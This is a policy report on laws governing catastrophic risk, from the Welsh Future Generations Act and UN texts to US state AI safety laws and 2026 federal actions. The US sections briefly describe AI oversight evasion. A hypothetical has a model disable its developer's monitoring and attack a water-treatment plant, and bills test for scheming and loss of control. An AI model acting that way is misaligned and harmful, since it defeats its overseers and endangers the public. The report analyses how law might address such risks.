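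The Welsh commissioner advises public bodies and can review how well they consider the long term. After a review under section 20 of the Act, the commissioner can make recommendations, and the body must publish a response. But the commissioner cannot overrule the body, fine it or stop a project. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, said she had "name and shame powers", according to Big Issue. In 2020 she announced a section 20 review of how nine public bodies bought goods and services.

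Welsh courts have given the Act little force. In one early case, campaigners challenged Neath Port Talbot council's decision to close a secondary school. The High Court judge refused permission for the part of the claim based on the Act, finding that it set only a general, aspirational duty towards the public as a whole and that judicial review was not the way to enforce that duty. A refusal of permission is not a strong precedent, but the reasoning would apply to most disputes under the Act. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told the Lords that the Welsh duties might be too vague to enforce and lacked a proper enforcement mechanism. He supported Lord Bird's bill because it tried to correct both faults.

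The Act has had some effect despite weak enforcement. Carnegie UK's *Today for Tomorrow* credits it with the rejection of a relief road for the M4 motorway, although the First Minister also cited the cost. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party cited the Welsh Government's 2021 pause on new road-building as proof that such a law can change decisions. Larks and Myers saw the effect on road-building as a point against the law, because the expected benefits of one cancelled road were 2.2 times its costs. Both accounts suggest that the Act influenced officials most on familiar environmental questions, where campaigners were already pressing them.

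In 2018, Cambridge researchers found that Welsh bodies did not seem to be considering catastrophic risks, but the Act was then only two years old. Thomas reports that auditors found in the same year that public bodies supported the Act's principles and were starting to change how they worked. The Cambridge finding may therefore partly reflect a slow start. Wales is also an imperfect test because its government has no power over defence or foreign policy, so it could not have done much about nuclear war.

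That excuse does not cover pandemics, because health is a Welsh responsibility and COVID-19 arrived less than two years after the Cambridge finding. The Welsh Act requires ministers to report after each Welsh parliamentary election on likely trends in wellbeing, but it has no equivalent of Lord Bird's clause on unlikely, high-impact risks and departments' plans for them. Officials would therefore have found it harder to comply with his bill without considering catastrophes.

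## United Nations declarations and draft articles on catastrophe

In September 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed new ways for the organization to deal with catastrophic and existential risks. Member states discussed his proposals for three years, then omitted or weakened most of them in the two texts they adopted in September 2024, the Pact for the Future and the Declaration on Future Generations. A separate treaty on disasters is still in preparation. The UN has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it.

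### Four proposals from 2021

Guterres set out the proposals in *Our Common Agenda*, a United Nations report on the organization's future. He wrote that humanity acquired the power to cause its own extinction when the nuclear age began, and that new technologies, climate change and diseases caught from animals were adding to the danger. He called for better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but thought governments should act without waiting to agree on them. His main proposals were:

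- an Emergency Platform, which would bring together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and experts in a global crisis, and would start automatically if the crisis was large enough;
- a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report for member states every five years;
- a Special Envoy for Future Generations, to represent the people who will be born over the coming century;
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, as a forum that would act on behalf of future generations and advise on global risks.

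The UN created the Trusteeship Council in 1945 to supervise territories on their way to self-government. The Council suspended its work in 1994, after Palau, the last of these territories, became independent.

Guterres wanted the platform to work in any type of crisis because nobody knows which extreme event will come next. But it would have coordinated a response only after a disaster had begun. Prevention would have depended on the risk report, the envoy and the Council, none of which could have forced a government to act.

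### How the emergency platform disappeared

Negotiators reduced the platform step by step until nothing was left of it but a general request.

| Date | Text | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | *Our Common Agenda* | The platform starts automatically in a large enough crisis |
| January 2024 | First draft of the Pact | The Secretary-General writes protocols and convenes a platform when needed |
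| May 2024 | First revision | The same, but with a separate, temporary platform for each crisis and protocols written in consultation with states |
| July 2024 | Second revision | The Secretary-General develops protocols with states, including criteria for starting and ending a platform |
| August 2024 | Third revision | The Secretary-General presents protocols for states to consider |
| September 2024 | Adopted Pact | The Secretary-General considers ways to strengthen the UN's response |

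Guterres had given up automatic activation before these negotiations began. A United Nations policy brief of March 2023 described the platform as a set of protocols for use when needed, not a standing body. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) explains that the Secretary-General would have decided when to use them, after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the governments concerned and other international bodies. The Secretary-General would have judged how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing arrangements could cope, without applying a numerical threshold.

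This discretion worried some participants, who wanted fixed criteria to keep politics out of the decision. Several countries in the Global South insisted that the platform respect their sovereignty. Hoffman expected developing countries and China to argue that only a crisis that hurt rich states would qualify, since debt or inflation can ruin many poor countries without alarming the rest of the world. Other critics thought the platform would duplicate the work of existing agencies, or pointed out that it came with no new money.

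In the second revision of the United Nations text, negotiators tried to meet these objections by adding the principles of "national ownership and consent" and a promise not to interfere with the Security Council. Hoffman, writing in the month of the summit, still expected states to agree on some kind of coordinating mechanism, but they did not. Action 54 of the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) does not mention a platform or protocols. In it, states ask the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States".

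The practical loss may be modest. Some critics argued that the Secretary-General could already convene governments in an emergency, and Guterres did so in April 2022, when he assembled a group to coordinate the response to rising food and energy prices. But an agreed procedure would be most useful in a catastrophe that left no time to negotiate one. Action 54 also does not request the regular exercises that Guterres had proposed to find gaps in the arrangements.

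Negotiators kept a definition of a "complex global shock" as an event that severely harms a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population and affects several sectors, such as health, food and finance. A severe pandemic would qualify, as would a supervolcanic eruption that ruined harvests. An armed conflict is not a shock "by itself", though its effects may spread across sectors. A nuclear war would therefore count, if at all, because of the famine and economic collapse that followed.

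### Other changes to the Pact

The United Nations published the first draft of the Pact on 26 January 2024. The table compares it with the adopted text on the points that matter most for catastrophic risk.

| Subject | First draft, January 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in general | "Potentially catastrophic and existential risks" | "Rising catastrophic and existential risks" |
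| Nuclear weapons | An "existential threat to humanity" | Nuclear war would bring "devastation upon all humankind" |
| Autonomous weapons | Conclude a binding ban "without delay" on those that function without human control | Urgently discuss an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
| Military uses of AI | Develop norms, rules and principles | Continue to assess risks and opportunities |
| Biological weapons | Explore measures on military biotechnology | Develop measures, possibly binding ones, to strengthen the existing ban |
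| Trusteeship Council | No new role | No new role |
| Review of progress | By the end of the 80th session, in September 2026 | At the start of the 83rd session, in September 2028 |

The general language about risk became stronger, while most specific commitments became weaker. This is common when many governments negotiate a text, because acknowledging a danger does not commit them to act. The provision on biological weapons is an exception, as negotiators added a promise to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and left open the possibility of new binding measures.

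On nuclear weapons, the loss of some specific requests probably matters more than the change of wording. The first draft called on the nuclear-armed states to prevent use by mistake or miscalculation, reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their strategies and discuss further cuts. The adopted Pact contains a broader promise to "take all possible steps to prevent nuclear war" but does not list those steps. It also repeats the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons completely.

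Negotiators also removed a first-draft passage that urged the Security Council to consider the effects of climate change on peace when setting up missions or discussing individual countries. Devex's *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future* attributes the deletion to objections from Russia and large emerging economies.

The adopted Pact promises to improve the UN's use of data and foresight, but its chapter on global governance does not ask for the proposed five-yearly report on catastrophic risks, or for any other regular report on them. The proposed new task for the Trusteeship Council was already missing from the first draft. Formally changing the Council's purpose would probably require an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify.

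### The Declaration on Future Generations

The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations*, from March 2024, would have required governments to guarantee the "rights of future generations to thrive in prosperity" and their right to the highest standard of health. By the second revision, the *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations*, the right to thrive had become an "opportunity", though future generations still had the right to health. In the adopted text, governments instead promise to protect a general right to health and to ensure well-being "for present and future generations".

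The difference could have mattered in court, because judges sometimes consult soft law when they interpret binding rules. If people not yet born have rights, somebody may be able to claim on their behalf that a government has violated those rights. The adopted Declaration refers throughout to "needs and interests", which are a much weaker basis for a legal claim. Negotiators also deleted a statement that today's challenges are "more foreseeable than in the past". Courts often ask whether a harm was foreseeable when they decide who is responsible for it, so a government worried about future lawsuits had a reason to want the statement removed.

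The first draft of the declaration would have encouraged the Secretary-General to appoint an envoy, and the second revision would have requested it. In the third revision, the United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*, member states only "take note" of the proposal, and the final text kept this wording. In diplomatic language, taking note of a proposal means neither approving nor rejecting it.

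The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) also provides for less monitoring than its first draft, which offered options including an annual forum, a review every five years, a permanent place on the General Assembly's agenda and an annual report. Under the final text, the Assembly will hold one high-level meeting during its 83rd session, from September 2028 to September 2029, and the Secretary-General will write one report for that meeting. Governments may agree to further meetings then, but the text does not provide for them.

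The adopted Declaration has ten principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions, none of which mentions human extinction or existential risk. The closest is a promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges". The third revision included the aim of "a safer world without nuclear weapons", but negotiators cut it. The commitments cover migration, education, population change, gender equality and the return of cultural property. Larks and Myers had feared that general concerns about wellbeing would crowd out extinction in Lord Bird's bill, and the same tendency is clearer in the Declaration.

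The Declaration defines future generations as those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". This definition assumes that humanity will survive, but the Declaration contains no promise to ensure that future generations will exist.

### Which states objected

Diplomats negotiated for 18 months and held many of the hardest rounds in private. The president of the General Assembly released the final drafts only on the eve of the summit, according to *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024). The public record therefore seldom shows which government asked for a particular cut.

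The last disputes before the summit were mainly about finance and development rather than extinction. Negotiators were using a "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024) reports that Pakistan objected to the fifth revision on behalf of a group of sixteen states, including China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela. The group was concerned about government debt restructuring, climate finance, and whether rich countries bear greater responsibility for sustainable development in general or only for climate change.

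At the summit on 22 September 2024, Russia proposed an amendment that would have barred the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Russia complained that Western countries had dictated much of the text and that governments had held no real negotiations. Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria supported the amendment. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly not consider it, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Declaration without a vote. Russia and Argentina later distanced themselves from the Pact's commitments.

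The lopsided vote is weak evidence that governments support action on catastrophic risk. It shows that most of them wanted to save a text they had spent 18 months negotiating. Negotiators had also already removed the emergency platform, the request for an envoy and other provisions that some of those governments might have resisted.

### What the Pact and the Declaration have achieved

Both texts are soft law, even where the Pact's commitments begin with the words "We decide to". The few instructions with more force are addressed to the UN itself. Under Article 98 of the Charter, the Secretary-General must carry out the tasks the Assembly assigns, so producing the report on future generations is a duty. Carrying out Action 54 is also a duty, although a Secretary-General could comply by considering possible approaches and adopting none.

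The first draft of the Pact would have had states review its progress by September 2026. The adopted text instead provides for a leaders' meeting in 2028, so there has been no formal review yet. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will have to write the report on future generations, but the Declaration does not require the successor to have an envoy.

Of the four proposals from 2021, the risk report has made the most visible progress, although the Pact did not request it. The UN published its first *Global Risk Report* in July 2025. It draws on a survey of more than 1,100 people in governments, business and other organizations, who rated 28 risks and judged how well prepared international institutions were for them. The survey is useful for finding neglected problems, but it does not estimate the likelihood of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The Secretary-General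 produced the report on his own authority, and a successor could stop it in the same way.

### A treaty on disasters

A separate and much less publicized process may produce a binding text. In 2016 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the General Assembly, completed eighteen draft articles on protecting people in disasters and recommended that states turn them into a treaty. The Assembly postponed a decision for years. In December 2024 it agreed that states should conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2027. Negotiators can change the articles before then.

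The Commission defined a disaster as a calamitous event, or series of events, that seriously disrupts the functioning of society. It must do so by causing at least one of the following:

- widespread loss of life;
- great human suffering and distress;
- mass displacement;
- large-scale damage to property or the environment.

This definition has no upper limit on severity and does not depend on the cause. It covers an earthquake that destroys a city, an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people, and a failure of the electricity grid caused by an AI system. The Commission did not intend it to cover political or economic crises as such, so it would probably not cover a permanent dictatorship established without mass death.

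The articles do not apply to the extent that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, already regulates the disaster response. After a nuclear war, that law would cover much of the relief in the countries that had fought, but the articles could still apply to famine in a neutral country thousands of kilometres away.

Draft article 9 is the most important for existential risk. It requires every state to reduce the risk of disasters by taking appropriate measures, including legislation, to prevent, mitigate and prepare for them. These measures include assessing risks, sharing information about them and running early-warning systems. A treaty that kept article 9 would impose a broader duty than the American Act of 2022 or Lord Bird's bill, both of which centred on assessments and plans.

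The word "appropriate" weakens the duty, because a state could spend heavily on flood defences, do nothing about laboratory safety and argue that its measures were appropriate. The articles do not rank disasters by severity or require states to consider very unlikely ones. They also create no court, inspectorate or penalty. The duty would still give domestic campaigners and other governments a legal standard to cite, which they lack today for most hazards.

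The rules on help are more detailed. A government has the main responsibility for protecting people on its territory. If a disaster "manifestly exceeds its national response capacity", it must seek help from other states, the UN or other organizations. Outsiders need its consent to provide help, but it must not withhold consent arbitrarily. These rules address a problem seen after Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, when the military government delayed foreign aid while survivors went without food and shelter.

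A state that receives a request for help has much lighter duties. It must consider the request promptly and reply, but it may refuse. Refusal seldom matters in an ordinary disaster, because there are nearly two hundred countries to ask, but it would matter a great deal in a global catastrophe. If smoke from a nuclear war halved harvests everywhere, a country that imports most of its grain would have a duty to ask for food, but every exporter could lawfully refuse.

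The articles' definition and duty of prevention would cover a global catastrophe, but their rules on relief assume, like the Sendai Framework, that somebody is able to help. Negotiators could partly fix this before 2027 by requiring states to agree in advance on food reserves, or to keep some exports flowing when supplies fall everywhere. Governments would find such promises burdensome and might break them when their own citizens were hungry, but a treaty could at least settle beforehand who is supposed to share what.

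### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI

The UN's work on AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, another annex to the Pact. In the Compact, governments recognize that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and promise to ensure human oversight. Guterres told the summit that the Pact contained the first "truly universal agreement" on governing AI, according to Mwangi and colleagues. But the Compact applies only to the "non-military domain", and in the Pact itself governments promise only to keep assessing military AI.

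The Compact led to two new institutions, and the General Assembly set their rules in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish a summary each year. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, although the United States voted against.

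The annual summary must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but cannot recommend a law against it. The panel also has no right to test models or see companies' internal research. This seriously limits its work on existential risk, because some of the best evidence about the most capable systems is inside the companies that build them. Given the thin evidence that Willis and colleagues found, a regular international review could still be useful by showing governments where the experts agree and what they have yet to study.

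The second institution is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss the panel's findings and compare policies. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The chairs summarize the discussion, and participants do not negotiate binding rules. The Dialogue gives countries with no large AI industry a place in a debate that the United States and China would otherwise dominate, but no control over what developers do.

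### The Guterres call and the Paris Call

On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such oversight would go well beyond the panel's task of reviewing research. To work, it would need access to the companies' models or computing facilities, and governments would have to grant that access by treaty or national law.

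A call by the Secretary-General has no legal force, and the deadline is extremely ambitious. States needed 18 months to negotiate the Pact, which is not binding, and they have allowed eleven years to turn the completed disaster articles into a treaty. They could adopt another declaration by November 2027, but a treaty with inspectors by then is very unlikely, particularly as Guterres will have left office and his successor may have other priorities. The case for the short deadline is that AI is changing much faster than treaties usually do, so rules that took a decade to write might come too late.

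Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have AI systems tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

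Guterres addressed all 193 member states, but governments would have to pass on any duties to the companies. The Paris Call includes some of the leading developers directly, and OpenAI and Anthropic could sign it although the United States did not. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Even a signatory can decide that outside testing is not appropriate for a particular model. The call also sets no common limits, so if two signatories found the same dangerous ability in their models, one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking its promise.

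## American safety rules for AI developers, federal and state

State laws in California, New York and Illinois impose duties on frontier AI developers. Congress has passed no equivalent law, but in 2026 the Trump administration began to influence which models companies could release, and to whom, through a voluntary review scheme, informal pressure and export controls.

### How the state laws work

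All three laws require a large developer to write down how it manages catastrophic risk, publish the document and follow it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) calls this document a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what precautions it then takes and how it uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The framework must also cover risks from the company's own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

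The laws all let the company set its own safety standard. It chooses which model abilities count as too dangerous and which precautions are sufficient, but those choices become binding once it adopts the framework. If a company promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons and then skips a test, the state can fine it.

The company must also publish a report whenever it releases a new model, summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outsiders took part in them. It must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. It can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

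The duties depend on the developer's size. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must have a framework. The fines in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up with revenue of $400 million that trained such a model would have to report a serious incident but would face no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

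California also bars developers from punishing employees who handle the risk of serious incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or their superiors. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Engineers in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's law has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on general employment law.

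### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislators had first tried a stricter approach. In August 2024 they passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, says the bill attracted a massive amount of media and lobbying attention. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely and undergo annual independent audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The Attorney General could have sought a court order and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, a maximum of at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

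Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account how people used a model, so strict rules would apply even to the basic functions of a large system. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He then convened a group of experts to propose a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

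Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the objection about smaller models applies equally to it. The main change was that the law demanded much less of developers, with no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model and no compulsory audit. During the bill's passage, legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Legislature analysis.

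The legislators acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A threshold based on computing power also becomes outdated as engineers learn to train equally capable models with less. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend changes to the statute's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

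### New York and Illinois

New York similarly weakened its RAISE Act after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's text closely and omits the prohibition.

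New York goes further than California in two ways. Developers there must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up a specialist office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York can respond to some new risks without another statute.

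Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a safety law for large AI developers and the first to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

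| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties require revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published framework | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
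| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
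| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for registration | Attorney General; the emergency management agency for registration |

A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. Fines from several states could add up, and bad publicity may cost more than the fine, but a company that expected to earn billions from a model would have little financial reason to delay it.

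### A near-disaster under the three laws

Suppose a large developer releases a model throughout the United States in February 2027. At noon on Monday 1 March, the company discovers that a copy of the model has disabled the software its engineers use to monitor it, broken into a city's water-treatment system without human direction, and begun to change the chemical doses. A plant operator notices and stops it, and nobody is hurt.

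All three laws treat deception of this kind as a "critical safety incident" if the model uses it to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that could have poisoned a city would probably qualify. The company would then face these deadlines:

- By noon on Tuesday 2 March, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
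- By noon on Thursday 4 March, it must report to New York's new office, and to the emergency management agency and Attorney General in Illinois.
- By Tuesday 16 March, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The reports are exempt from public-records laws. California and New York publish only annual summaries that do not identify the companies, and Illinois will do the same. None of the three laws requires the company to withdraw the model.

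The company would not have to report the attack to any of the states if a criminal had directed it and the model had helped without deceiving its developer. The other three kinds of critical safety incident all require harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with the weights that leads to death or injury. In this case, the operator stopped the attack before it did harm. The company would not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model either, until somebody was hurt. This is a serious gap, because officials can learn from near-misses before people die.

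No state official could have stopped the release in February. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating a model without registering, but the registration form covers only the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. If the company had promised in its framework to withhold any model that could attack infrastructure, the release would have broken that promise, and the Attorney General could have sought a fine. SB 1047 would have provided a stronger remedy by letting the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety, but someone outside the company would still have had to know about the danger in time.

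### Federal bills for review before release

Two bills in Congress would have had federal officials examine AI models before the public could use them. The first, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it on 19 December 2024 with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

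The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. The developer would have tested its model using an evaluation designed by the office and sent it the results. The office would have compared the model's abilities with a "baseline" of what a person could do without such a model. If a textbook already enabled someone to make a particular poison, a model that gave the same instructions would have added little risk.

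The head of the office could then have opened a review lasting no more than 90 days. If the developer had not done enough to reduce a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk to national security, the office could have prohibited the release. It would have had to explain its decision, and the developer could have requested another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

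In the water-treatment example, this office could have blocked the model if the tests had revealed its skill at cyberattacks. But the bill expressly barred the office from requiring these evaluations to cover any other kind of risk. A model that was likely to escape human control would have passed if it was unremarkable at hacking and weapons design. The review also would have applied only when a model left the developer's custody, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally for any length of time. The state laws are broader on both points, but they give officials no power to block a model's release or use.

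Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill would have the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

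Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the department test for loss of control, which Romney's bill left out, and for "scheming", in which a system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including options as drastic as nationalization. Developers would have to participate in the tests, but the bill does not set a pass mark. A company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done badly, unless Congress later gave the department power to block the release.

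The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Congress has enacted very little legislation on AI. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of bills, listed only one enacted statute, which concerns sexual images published without consent. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers had sponsors from both parties but had not passed either chamber.

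### The 2026 executive order and the action against Anthropic

President Trump took up the idea of review before release in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order directs a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the president could not lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority, and the order cites none.

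Ten days later the administration used a different power, export control. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, according to Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

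Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a report from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, had apparently prompted the letter. The article criticizes the decision as arbitrary because there had been no formal testing and there was no agreed threshold for danger. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on safety grounds or punishing the company.

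The administration also intervened before a release. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by federal officials, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. It also reported a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases.

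The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two months later, the public still did not know which models it covered, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in the legal publication Lawfare. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is a large omission, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. Officials could persuade an American company to delay releasing one, but they have much less influence over a Chinese laboratory.

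Conner describes the result as a de facto licensing system, which is largely fair. A company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's products has a strong reason to wait for approval, even if the order describes this as a choice. But the system lacks most of the features that make a licence predictable. Romney's bill had a published test, a 90-day limit, a duty to give reasons and an appeal. The 2026 arrangements have no public criteria and no known right of appeal, and a new president could abandon them without asking Congress. Their main advantage for catastrophic risk is speed, since officials acted against two models within days while Congress had spent years without passing a law.

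### Attempts to override the state laws

Many technology companies and Republican politicians want a single national policy to replace state laws. They argue that AI is a national industry, that dozens of different rules would burden developers, and that delays would help China. Congress can override state law by passing a federal statute, a power known as preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to add similar wording to the annual defence act also failed.

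President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome. The National Law Review noted that the order did not deter New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of December 2026, no federal statute has displaced any of the three laws.

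The three laws are easier to defend because they are similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states. Companies can meet the different reporting deadlines by sending every report within 72 hours. MultiState suggests that coordination between states could also strengthen the laws against federal challenges, presumably because it weakens the complaint that state rules conflict.

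As a partial compromise, all three laws let state officials allow developers to follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois accepts only federal rules that also require equivalent audits. Congress could therefore create a single national procedure without lowering the standard. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would leave developers with few binding duties on catastrophic risk. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker defended the Illinois law on this ground, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to.

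### Whether disclosure reduces the risk

Supporters of the state laws argue that disclosure changes what companies do. Before SB 53, major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily and could drop a promise when a competitor moved ahead. Now a company that breaks its promise risks a fine, and its safety staff can report it. Publication also lets researchers compare companies and criticize weak precautions. This approach suits a field where officials know less than the developers, because a detailed government standard could be wrong or soon be outdated.

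Critics reply that a company can comply with these laws while releasing a model it knows is dangerous. It can write a vague framework, and because it can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to promise less. It can also change the framework. The laws allow 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a company could apparently relax a safeguard, release a model the next day and disclose the change weeks later. California's legislators acknowledged the limits of their approach, writing that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which the statute does not directly require.

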